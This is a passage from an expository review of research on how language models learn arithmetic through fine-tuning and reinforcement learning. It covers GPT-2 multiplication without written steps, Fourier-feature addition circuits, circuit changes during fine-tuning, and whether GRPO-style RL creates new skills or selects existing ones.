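| 4 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At nine digits, the model that answers directly is also about 11 times faster than the one that writes out its steps. The higher score at nine digits than at seven is probably due to differences between runs. With this method, GPT-2 Small still needed some written steps to multiply eleven-digit numbers.

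Gains on other tasks are smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, gradually removing the steps brought Mistral 7B to an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for training on answers alone and 0.68 with written steps. Phi-3 improved only from 0.28 to 0.31. Most of the evidence for a new mechanism therefore comes from multiplication, where every problem follows the same procedure.

GPT-2's zero accuracy after training on answers alone is better evidence that it lacked the mechanism than a failed prompt would be. The model had hundreds of thousands of chances to learn the answer format, so formatting cannot explain the failure, and a hidden mechanism for nine-digit multiplication would have had ample opportunity to emerge. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-2 lacked the mechanism's components, because it might have had useful ones that this training never connected.

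### Storing products and fetching them later

To see what the gradual method builds, Bai and colleagues trained the smallest network on which it worked, a transformer with 2 layers and 4 attention heads per layer. It multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after 13 passes through the data. The same architecture trained only on answers reached about 1%.

In the successful network, each first-layer head attends to just two digits at a time, one from each number. It does this at many positions along the string, including positions where the model has nothing to predict yet. Information about each pair stays in the residual stream at that position. When the model produces an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the few positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

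For example, computing the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015 requires the products 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0. First-layer heads store the first pair of digits at the position of the second number's units digit, and the other two pairs at the position of its hundreds digit. They store the pairs for the tens column, which the carry depends on, at the position of the first answer digit. Second-layer heads read from all of these positions when the model is about to output the hundreds digit, 9. Storing the pairs in advance makes two layers sufficient, because the four first-layer heads at the final position could not collect so many digits by themselves.

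"Storing products" is slightly loose as a description. The output of a first-layer head is approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are vectors for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. This sum identifies the pair, but turning it into a product takes a nonlinear step, for which the MLP layers are the natural place. Bai and colleagues call their own analysis partial, and they don't trace that step.

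Bai and colleagues also changed single input digits in the successful network, and each change affected the answer digits it should, whereas the network trained on answers alone lacked some of the links from early input digits to middle answer digits. Linear probes read the running value $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from the successful network. These results fit the store-and-fetch account well, but that account rests mostly on attention patterns. They did not patch a stored pair from one problem into another to check that the answer changed accordingly.

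In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) ran a test of that kind on a different network, with 6 layers and 4.8 million weights. Their training data had a space between adjacent digits and no written steps. They paired problems whose thousands columns had the same or nearly the same sum but received different carries, then copied the activation at the space just before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. The output changed to the digit that the other problem's carry would produce in 46% of cases when they copied the activation after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth.

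This test can't distinguish the carry from the running value because the paired problems had matching sums. Either way, the network depends on an internal quantity that the column method requires. For the ten-thousands digit, the information appeared first at a neighbouring space and later at the space before the digit. This resembles storing and fetching, though Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the heads responsible.

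### Why training on answers alone stalls

In the network that Bai and colleagues trained only on answers, the error fell almost immediately on the units, tens and leading digits, and then on the hundreds digit. The four digits from the thousands to the millions never became reliable. The network got about 81% of individual digits right but only 1% of whole answers, and training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help. A network with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer stalled in the same way.

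The first and last digits of the answer are easier than the middle ones, which has little to do with carrying. The last digit depends only on the product of the two numbers' last digits. The first depends mostly on the size of the two numbers, so 8 × 5 suggests that 8331 × 5015 starts with a 4. A middle digit depends on many products at once, and a rough estimate doesn't help to find it. Transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) showed a related pattern when they learned to multiply a long number by a single digit, learning the answer's digits from both ends inwards.

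Bai and colleagues then asked whether the network could learn the middle digits if training pointed it to the right quantity. They attached a small linear readout to each of two second-layer heads and added a penalty for predicting the running value wrongly:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

$z_k^h$ is the readout from head $h$ at answer digit $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty (it is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in removal smoothing). With this penalty, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It still received the intermediate results as training targets. For 8331 × 5015, these are the running values in the table above (5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4). The experiment therefore shows that the network can learn without written steps, but not that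 it can learn without any help on the intermediate steps.

The two kinds of help led to somewhat different mechanisms. Like the other network, the one trained with the added penalty gathers pairs of digits in its first layer, but it also has a second-layer head that attends to all the digits needed for the current column at once.

Other studies have succeeded by training on answers alone. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained transformers from random weights on five-digit products. With a single layer, whole-answer accuracy was 0%. The units digit was always right and the leading digit was right 91% of the time, but accuracy on most middle digits was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Adding layers raised whole-answer accuracy to 79.1%, and combining more layers with writing the answer backwards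 raised it to 99.9%.

This is hard to reconcile with the 12-layer network that failed on four-digit products even though its answers were written backwards. Qiu and colleagues used twice the learning rate and trained on about 320,000 randomly drawn examples, whereas Bai and colleagues reused a set of 80,800. Either difference might matter, but neither group varied them one at a time.

The format of the numbers can matter as much. Satariyan and colleagues got whole-answer accuracies of 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with spaces between the digits, and 1% in a single run without them. They suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. The spaces could also help by providing extra positions for computation, and Satariyan and colleagues have not yet distinguished between these explanations. Deng and colleagues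 also list a model with 2 billion weights that scored 0.90 on five-digit products without written steps, after training on a mixture of short and long problems.

These results make GPT-2's scores of zero weaker evidence that it lacked useful parts. Satariyan and colleagues' networks all started from random weights, yet a change of spacing shifted the score between 1% and 89%. Successful training depends heavily on gradient descent finding a route to the solution, so a model with useful parts could still score zero.

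### What GPT-2 itself built

The reverse engineering also leaves the question about GPT-2 unanswered, because Bai and colleagues trained their network from random weights, partly to exclude the effects of pretraining. The network they label "standard fine-tuning" also started from random weights, so their comparison involves no fine-tuning in the usual sense.

Their network shows what this kind of training can build, and that a transformer can learn four-digit multiplication without pretraining. But GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and had already been trained on a lot of text containing numbers. It may have reused existing attention heads or digit representations, such as the periodic codes found both in pretrained models and in the small multiplier. It may also use a different method, since there are many ways to arrange the 16 products of digit pairs across 12 layers.

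Pretraining may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. After training on answers alone, GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit products right, while the 12-layer network that started from random weights got 1%. But GPT-2 also had ten times as many training problems, and the networks differ in their number of heads and exact input format, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

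Settling the matter would require an experiment on GPT-2 Small. Researchers would train it on four-digit multiplication, gradually removing the written steps and saving the weights at every stage. They would also train two control networks on the same data and schedule. One would have GPT-2 Small's architecture but random weights. The other would be GPT-2 Small with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys what they computed. Each version would need several runs because the results depend heavily on the random seed.

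If GPT-2 learned faster than both controls, the next step would be to find out what it had reused from pretraining. Patching between matched problems, as Satariyan and colleagues did, could locate the heads that carry digit pairs and running values in the fine-tuned model. Researchers could then restore the pretrained weights of those heads, one head at a time. A head that still did its job with its old weights would count as inherited. If accuracy collapsed, fine-tuning would have changed something in that head that multiplication depends on. The head's behaviour on ordinary text before fine-tuning might show how large the change was.

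The experiment should also cover nine-digit products. The small network handled only four digits, so random weights may be a good enough starting point for short numbers, and GPT-2 may have needed its pretraining for long ones.

### What current models do in one pass

Deng and colleagues (2024) also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with five solved examples in the prompt and no written steps. GPT-3.5 got 2% of four-digit products right and GPT-4 got 4%, and neither got any five-digit products right. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) measured much higher scores for newer models on four-digit products, using ten solved examples with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.2%. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3%, but only 90.6% when the researchers ran it on their own machines.

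Errors can still occur on much smaller numbers. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 to reply with only an integer and checked every product in order of size. The model was correct up to 126 × 126, but gave 10314 instead of 10414 for 127 × 82. Only the hundreds digit is wrong, and it is one too low, as it would be after a mistaken carry.

Small open models make similar mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B answered 26.5% of three-digit products correctly without written steps. Its wrong digits were off by one 64% of the time in the ten-thousands place and 85% of the time in the hundred-thousands place. In the tens place, 92.7% of its wrong digits had the correct parity. Guessing would not produce either pattern, so the model seems to have part of a multiplication procedure already.

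In the Qwen2.5 family, Sato measured the correlation between accuracy on products and how often the numbers involved appear in a large collection of web text. It was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, which suggests that small models partly rely on memorised products and that large ones compute more of their answers. These models had all been instruction-tuned, so the result does not show when they learned to compute products.

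Models do far better on long numbers when they are allowed to write out their working. In June 2026, an informal test called *LLM Mental Math* (2025) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 seven multiplication problems, five times each. The hardest used nine-digit numbers, and all three models answered every problem correctly each time.

If the GPT-2 experiment were repeated on a current model, fine-tuning could therefore easily reuse an existing mechanism. If the model can already multiply four-digit numbers in one pass, fine-tuning on four-digit products may only make an existing procedure more reliable. Researchers would first have to find the number length at which the model's direct answers fail, then check whether training extends the existing procedure to longer numbers or builds a new one.

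## Which parts of a newly learned skill come from pretraining

Nobody has analyzed the internals of the GPT-2 that learned to multiply nine-digit numbers, so we can only guess what it inherited from pretraining. Addition of small numbers is better understood. A fine-tuned GPT-2 adds using number representations that it formed during pretraining on ordinary text, and a network that starts with only those representations can learn the rest from examples. Fine-tuning can also build a new mechanism from pretrained components, which is a middle case between reusing an existing mechanism and building one from nothing.

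### How GPT-2-XL adds 15 and 93

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion weights) on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers being added went up to 260, and GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520, so each answer is one token. After 50 passes through 27,400 examples, the model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

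The researchers tracked how the answer formed by converting the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction, skipping the later layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. Other components then raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as the answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10.

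A rough estimate and a few remainders are enough to determine the sum of 15 and 93. Both numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, so their sum is even. They leave 0 and 3 when divided by 5, so the sum leaves 3. The even numbers that leave 3 are 8, 18, 28 and so on, spaced ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify 108. The remainder on division by 10, which is 8, follows from the other two remainders and gives a second way to find the last digit.

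In the model, these constraints take the form of waves over the possible answers. The score of a candidate $n$ is roughly

$$\text{score}(n) \approx \sum_T A_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (n - 108)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the period of a wave and $A_T$ its strength. The wave with period 2 peaks at every even number, and the one with period 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. A wave with period 520 has one broad peak, which the model places only roughly. When Zhou and colleagues kept that wave alone, about 97% of answers were wrong, while the wave with period 2 alone gave the right parity 99.6% of the time. They call these waves Fourier features, after the mathematical method of splitting a signal into waves.

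They then removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. Accuracy with nothing removed was 99.7%.

| Removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLP layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, its errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers estimate the size of the answer and attention computes the remainders. The last column suggests that these roles overlap somewhat, because removing a type of wave from both the MLP layers and attention does far more damage than removing it only from the one that mainly uses it.

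### What the embeddings contribute

The short waves are already present in GPT-2-XL's embeddings, its table of token vectors. The vectors for the numbers 0 to 520, taken in numerical order, contain strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models have similar ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, no such waves appeared, and accuracy stopped at 94.44% after 500 passes through the data. This network had learned to estimate the sum, with all its errors within 2 of the right answer, but had not learned to compute remainders.

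A further experiment isolates the effect of the pretrained embeddings. GPT-2 Small, trained on addition from random weights, reached only 53.95% accuracy. When the researchers gave it frozen pretrained embeddings and again started every other weight at random, it reached 100% with all five random seeds and learned much faster.

In that network, the attention and MLP layers had no pretraining, so training on addition must have built everything that combines the two numbers. This is the clearest example of training building a new mechanism on top of pretrained components, though it isn't fine-tuning in the usual sense. GPT-2 normally uses the same table to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so the frozen pretrained embeddings probably gave the network a periodic code for its answers as well as its inputs.

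The experiment does not show that the periodic waves made the difference, because pretrained number vectors also place numbers of similar size close together. Filtering the short waves out of the embeddings before freezing them would help test whether the waves matter, as would shuffling the vectors among the numbers.

It is also less clear how much fine-tuning added in GPT-2-XL, which began with pretrained weights in every layer. Two other pretrained models, GPT-J and Phi-2, could add when the prompt contained four solved examples, and their layers produced waves with the same periods. Their errors were mostly multiples of 10, which is consistent with getting the remainders right and the size wrong. GPT-2-XL may therefore have had a weak version of the whole mechanism before fine-tuning. Running the same analysis on the model before fine-tuning would test this.

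### The same features without pretraining

Periodic number features can also develop without pretraining, as they did in the small multiplication network that Bai and colleagues trained from random weights by gradually removing written steps. In its last layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, like the two ends of a prism, and digits that face each other differ by 5. The network that failed to learn multiplication shows no such pattern.

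In the successful network, a constant plus waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 accounts for a median of 84% of the variation across digits in the embeddings, and 99% in the last layer. The 99% is strong evidence, but the 84% is weaker than it looks because those waves span five of the nine dimensions in which ten values can vary, so they would account for about 56% of a random pattern. Digits also allow only five possible periods, so it is less surprising that GPT-2-XL has some of the same ones.

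Satariyan and colleagues trained a multiplication network from random weights, and it learned to arrange the digits on a circle in order of value. Networks in *Context Staircase* (2026) learned plain addition from scratch and separated odd from even numbers late in training.

These results seem to conflict with the from-scratch GPT-2-XL, which had no periodic features. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how numbers are split into tokens. If a sum spans several tokens, the network must compute each token separately, as a sum that wraps round at 1,000 in the paper's experiments. Networks trained from scratch on such problems developed circular features. If the whole sum is one token, nothing wraps round, several strategies can work, and which features appear depends on the optimiser. Zhou and colleagues used single-token sums, whereas each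 column of a long multiplication wraps round at 10.

On this account, GPT-2 could have learned from a different task what it gained from pretraining. The low score of GPT-2 Small trained from random weights then reflects the solution that training on single-token sums happened to reach, and is weak evidence of what the architecture can learn.

Fu and colleagues also show that waves in an embedding are not enough for a model to read off remainders. Write a number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is its last digit, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

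$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

The strength of the period-10 wave depends only on $A$. If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.01$, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 8 map to values between 8 and 9, so the last digit is easy to read. If $A = B = 1$, the wave is just as strong, but 108 and 99 both map to 18, so the value no longer determines the last digit.

The same thing happens in trained networks. A transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, both developed these waves when trained on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings but about 0 on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a randomly drawn one, preserving only how often each number appeared, the transformer still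 developed the waves, but the remainders were no longer readable.

This check supports the original interpretation for GPT-2. Probes recovered remainders almost perfectly from pretrained models ranging from 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2 Small, to 671 billion. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 therefore already had remainders that later layers could use, and it had learned them from the way numbers occur in text.

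### Inheritance that is not about numbers

Pretraining can help with arithmetic even when the text contains almost no digits. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) pretrained a network of GPT-2's size on web text. They first removed arithmetic symbols from the text and turned most numbers into words, leaving digits only in common dates and times. They then taught this network and an untrained network with the same architecture to add and subtract single digits.

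Neither network could handle zero if the training problems never used it as a standalone number. When some training problems did, the pretrained network needed on average 48.5% fewer of them to match the other network's accuracy. With 64 such problems among about 10,000, the pretrained network solved more than 60% of new problems with zero.

The pretraining data contained very few digit tokens, so the pretrained model's advantage probably came from elsewhere in the network. The data did contain number words and words such as "nothing", which might have helped. The advantage could also have come from attention patterns that suit any sequence, or from weights of a convenient size. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each matrix would test the last possibility.

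A decision task from neuroscience gives a hint about where such general machinery is located. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) turned an experiment with moving coloured dots into text. Each prompt gives a cue, "motion" or "colour", followed by numbers giving the strength of the evidence. Suppose the cue is "colour", motion is 0.3 to the left and 0.7 to the right, and colour is 0.6 green and 0.4 red. The model must ignore the motion, compare the colour values, and answer "Choose left", because green is stronger and stands for left.

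Pretrained GPT-2 learned this task with a tenth of the examples that the same architecture needed when trained from random weights. Lin then switched off attention heads one at a time. The fine-tuned GPT-2 depended most on heads in its middle and later layers, and the same heads mattered across training settings. The from-scratch network depended only on heads in its first layer, some of which attended to the numbers in the prompt. Lin concludes that GPT-2 solved the task with general-purpose heads from pretraining and that the from-scratch network built specialised ones.

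The two networks do seem to work differently, but the evidence that the later heads are inherited is indirect. Lin infers it from their attention patterns, which look unspecialised and are missing from the from-scratch network. Comparing these heads with the same heads in GPT-2 before fine-tuning would test this more directly. The heads may also matter simply because they help GPT-2 write fluent text. Any output other than the correct choice counts as an error, so switching off such a head could lower the score without affecting the decision. Lin notes that the study covers one task and is largely qualitative.

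Part of the decision itself may also come from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work that found how pretrained GPT-2 Small judges whether one number is greater than another. If fine-tuning used that ability, the new part would be whatever lets the cue select which pair of numbers to compare, but nobody has looked for this mechanism.

### New connections between the same components

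*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's circuit keeps its components and changes its connections during fine-tuning, as expected if fine-tuning builds new mechanisms from existing parts. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. The pretrained model got between 16% and 40% of these right. Fine-tuning all the weights raised this to between 79% and 100%.

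To find the circuits, they needed to know how much each connection matters. Patching would answer this directly, but it takes a separate run for every connection. Wang and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. They run the model on a clean problem, such as 12 + 7, and a corrupted one, such as 12 − 7, and score each connection $E$ by

$$\text{score}(E) = \left| (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

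The first bracket is the difference in that connection's signal between the two problems. The gradient $\nabla_{e_k} L$ estimates how much a small change in the signal would change the loss. It can be close to zero at one point even when the connection matters, so the method averages it over $m = 5$ points between the clean and corrupted signals. The top 5% of connections form the circuit.

The researchers compared circuits from successive stages of fine-tuning and counted the components and connections that had been added or removed. On the three tasks for which they report the ratio, connections changed two to three times as much as components, relative to the size of the original circuit. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and most of the changed connections were in the middle layers.

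This result is hard to interpret because the method also found good circuits in the model before fine-tuning. Their faithfulness was 77.52% on addition and subtraction and above 80% on the other tasks. But a faithful circuit reproduces the model's mistakes too. If the model answers 12 + 7 with 18, a faithful circuit also produces 18. The early circuits may therefore do little more than recognise the format of an arithmetic problem and produce a plausible number.

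Wang and colleagues checked that these circuits are not noise. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, extracted the circuits again, and found much more agreement in the pretrained model than in a network with random weights. This shows that the model handles such prompts consistently, but not that it does so using a rough form of addition.

Another reason not to treat high overlap between components as evidence of reuse is that overlap depends partly on how researchers count. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If a head has 20 connections in the circuit and each independently has an even chance of dropping out, the chance that the head disappears is about one in a million, even though it loses half its connections on average. The list of components would then look almost the same after fine-tuning even if the computation were quite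 different.

The greater change in connections is not clear evidence of construction either. Pandere and colleagues also found lower overlap for connections than for heads, in a case that otherwise looks like reuse. Wang and colleagues add up the changes between successive stages, so a connection that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice. Some turnover is likely among connections that score close to the 5% cut-off.

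A training experiment gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues trained the model again with larger LoRA matrices in the five layers where connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this model reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On sequences, it reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7%. The changes therefore point to layers where learning happens, but they do not show what those layers learned.

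A two-step task tests more directly whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. Before fine-tuning, the model solved only 0.9% of problems like (61 − 45) × 45, far below its scores on single operations. After fine-tuning with LoRA, it solved about 65%. Of the 100 strongest connections in the circuit for the two-step task, 69 were also among the strongest when the researchers merged the circuits for its two operations. This overlap is consistent with the model combining existing procedures, but the circuits for addition and multiplication already shared 51 of their top 100 connections. The extra 18 are modest evidence, and comparing the two-step circuit with one for an unrelated task would give a fairer baseline.

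Researchers can show that a component has kept its function after fine-tuning only by testing that function directly. The work on entity tracking included such a test, but nobody has reported one for these arithmetic tasks. If inserting a fine-tuned head's outputs into the pretrained Pythia improved its answers, the later layers could already use those outputs before fine-tuning. If the insertion had no effect, fine-tuning more likely built the connections to those layers.

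### Learning the digits in the same order

Another way to look for what a skill takes from pretraining is to compare how pretrained and untrained networks learn it. *Shattered Compositionality* trained transformers to add four numbers, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. People start with the units when they add. Networks trained from random weights learned the thousands digit first and then worked down to the units, even when they had to write the answer backwards. Pythia-1B, which got 0% of these sums right before fine-tuning, learned the digits in the same order.

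The training data can explain this order without reference to what a network already has, using mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. If the numbers are random, the units digit of 349 gives no information about the units digit of the sum, since the other three numbers could shift it to any value. The same is true of the tens and hundreds digits. The hundreds digit of 349 does give some information about the thousands digit of the sum, because larger numbers have larger sums. A network can therefore make early progress only on the thousands digit.

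The lower digits become easier once the network represents carries. If $a_i$ is a digit of the first number, $e_i$ the digit of the sum in the same column and $c_{i-1}$ the carry out of that column, then

$$I(a_i; e_i) = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad I(a_i; e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0$$

For example, if the units column carries 3, its four digits must add up to between 30 and 36, so the sum's last digit is at most 6. In an experiment that supports this account, networks trained on answers with random thousands digits did no better than guessing on the other three digits. Their error rates also stayed near 90% when the thousands digit was correct but did not count towards the loss.

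A shared learning order is therefore to be expected whether or not Pythia-1B inherited useful parts. The order does suggest that pretraining had not given the model a working right-to-left procedure for carrying, since that should have led it to learn the units digit earlier. Readable remainders like those found in GPT-2 might have had the same effect, so Pythia-1B may not have used them here. But a model could inherit good representations of digits and still be unable to use them until it learned to carry. The study tracked errors, not circuits, so its results don't distinguish these possibilities.

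The score of 0% does not show that Pythia-1B was unable to add. The slightly larger Pythia-1.4B got 18.3% of Wang and colleagues' two-number problems right before fine-tuning, so Pythia-1B may also have had some ability to add, but not enough for four numbers.

The speed of learning is also inconclusive. Pythia-1B was still making mistakes after 200,000 training steps, while a network with about 10 million weights learned the task from scratch in roughly 60,000. But the small network used ten times the learning rate, and larger networks trained from scratch also needed more steps, so the gap doesn't show that pretraining didn't help. A fairer comparison would train Pythia-1B and a randomly initialised copy with identical settings. Any digit that the pretrained model learned much earlier would be a good place to look for a part of the skill inherited from pretraining.

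## Reinforcement learning on tasks the model never solved before

Several studies report that reinforcement learning (RL) taught models to solve problems they had failed hundreds of times. Most fine-tuning gives a model correct answers to imitate, but in RL the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reports are surprising because RL seems unable to create a skill when the model has no successes to reinforce. To judge them, readers need to know how rare success was before training and what the model does differently afterwards.

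### Why repeated failure teaches nothing

RL with checkable rewards, also called verifiable rewards, uses tasks that a program can mark, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage of

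$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the hardest problems, where new ways of reasoning would help most, are the likeliest to give no signal.

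However, a model that seems unable to do a task may only do it rarely. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 10% |

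A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail 128 times in a row, and has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. RL can still find its rare successes because training involves far more attempts than most tests do. With a typical 768 answers per training step, the model would produce at least one correct answer in about half the steps.

### From 0% to 100% by selection

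Multiplication is a clear example of RL producing a large gain without a new skill. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained networks with GPT-2's architecture from random weights on a mixture of examples, some with the whole school method written out and the rest with only the problem and the answer. When a quarter of the examples for five-digit numbers included the written steps, the networks scored close to 0% when the most probable next token was always selected. After training switched to GRPO, accuracy rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

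Before RL, the networks had already learned to multiply by writing out the steps, but they did so only about as often as the training data did. Otherwise they guessed, with roughly a one in ten billion chance of being right. Always choosing the most probable token led to a guess, which hid the skill completely. RL rewarded the written-out solutions because their answers were right, and the networks began to write out the steps every time.

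RL helped only if it started from a checkpoint that had begun to learn from the written examples. On seven-digit numbers, with written steps in 10% of examples, none of three runs learned the written method, and RL failed too. Tsilivis and colleagues also studied a simpler task, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of minus ones. A guess is right half the time, so keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of a written solution at each round. Starting from 10%, the share of written solutions grows to 18%, 31% and 47%.

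Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a model similarly learned to select between two methods during RL. They first trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic with invented symbols, using solutions that worked forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or a random mixture of both. Forward solutions suit problems that ask for a result, and backward solutions suit problems that ask for an unknown input. After RL on longer problems, the model trained on both methods used each on the problems it suited and scored at least 95%. Models trained on only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%.

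The experiments showed no new methods, but training lasted at most 1,000 steps and used LoRA and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. All three choices would make a new method less likely.

### Do base models catch up?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual problems. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256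 attempts.

A model can reach a correct answer by luck if it makes many attempts, so the researchers read the written solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of 25 school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. The researchers also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

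RL can lose rare solutions because it samples only a small group of attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 8% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces most of the lost coverage to such problems. Keeping the model close to its starting version on these problems improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

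A later paper, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), suggests that much of what RL adds is not new knowledge. It compares 20 released RL models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, RL mostly taught it to finish within the limit. On problems where RL helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on those problems.

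Yang also counted the problems that the RL model solved but the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the problems where the reverse happened. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Because eight attempts is a small sample, Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. After further sampling and reading, only five held up as new solutions.

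In *AuXSpec* (2026), by contrast, RL's lead persisted over many attempts. The paper describes a model with 27 billion weights that turns descriptions of programs into formal specifications. After 256 attempts, the RL model had solved 96.3% of 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve. More attempts might narrow it further, but this is good evidence that RL made some problems solvable within a realistic number of attempts.

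### Partial credit for unsolved tasks

If a model never fully solves a task, rewarding partly correct answers can give it something to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by their coloured tape. Qwen3-4B had to write programs, in a syntax the researchers invented, that accepted tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, which suggests an average success rate below about 0.03%.

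Ordinary RL made no progress. The researchers then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, so that some answers could score higher than others even in a group where none passed every test. This also stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test, but it was a useful warm-up. When the researchers switched back to rewarding only full success, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

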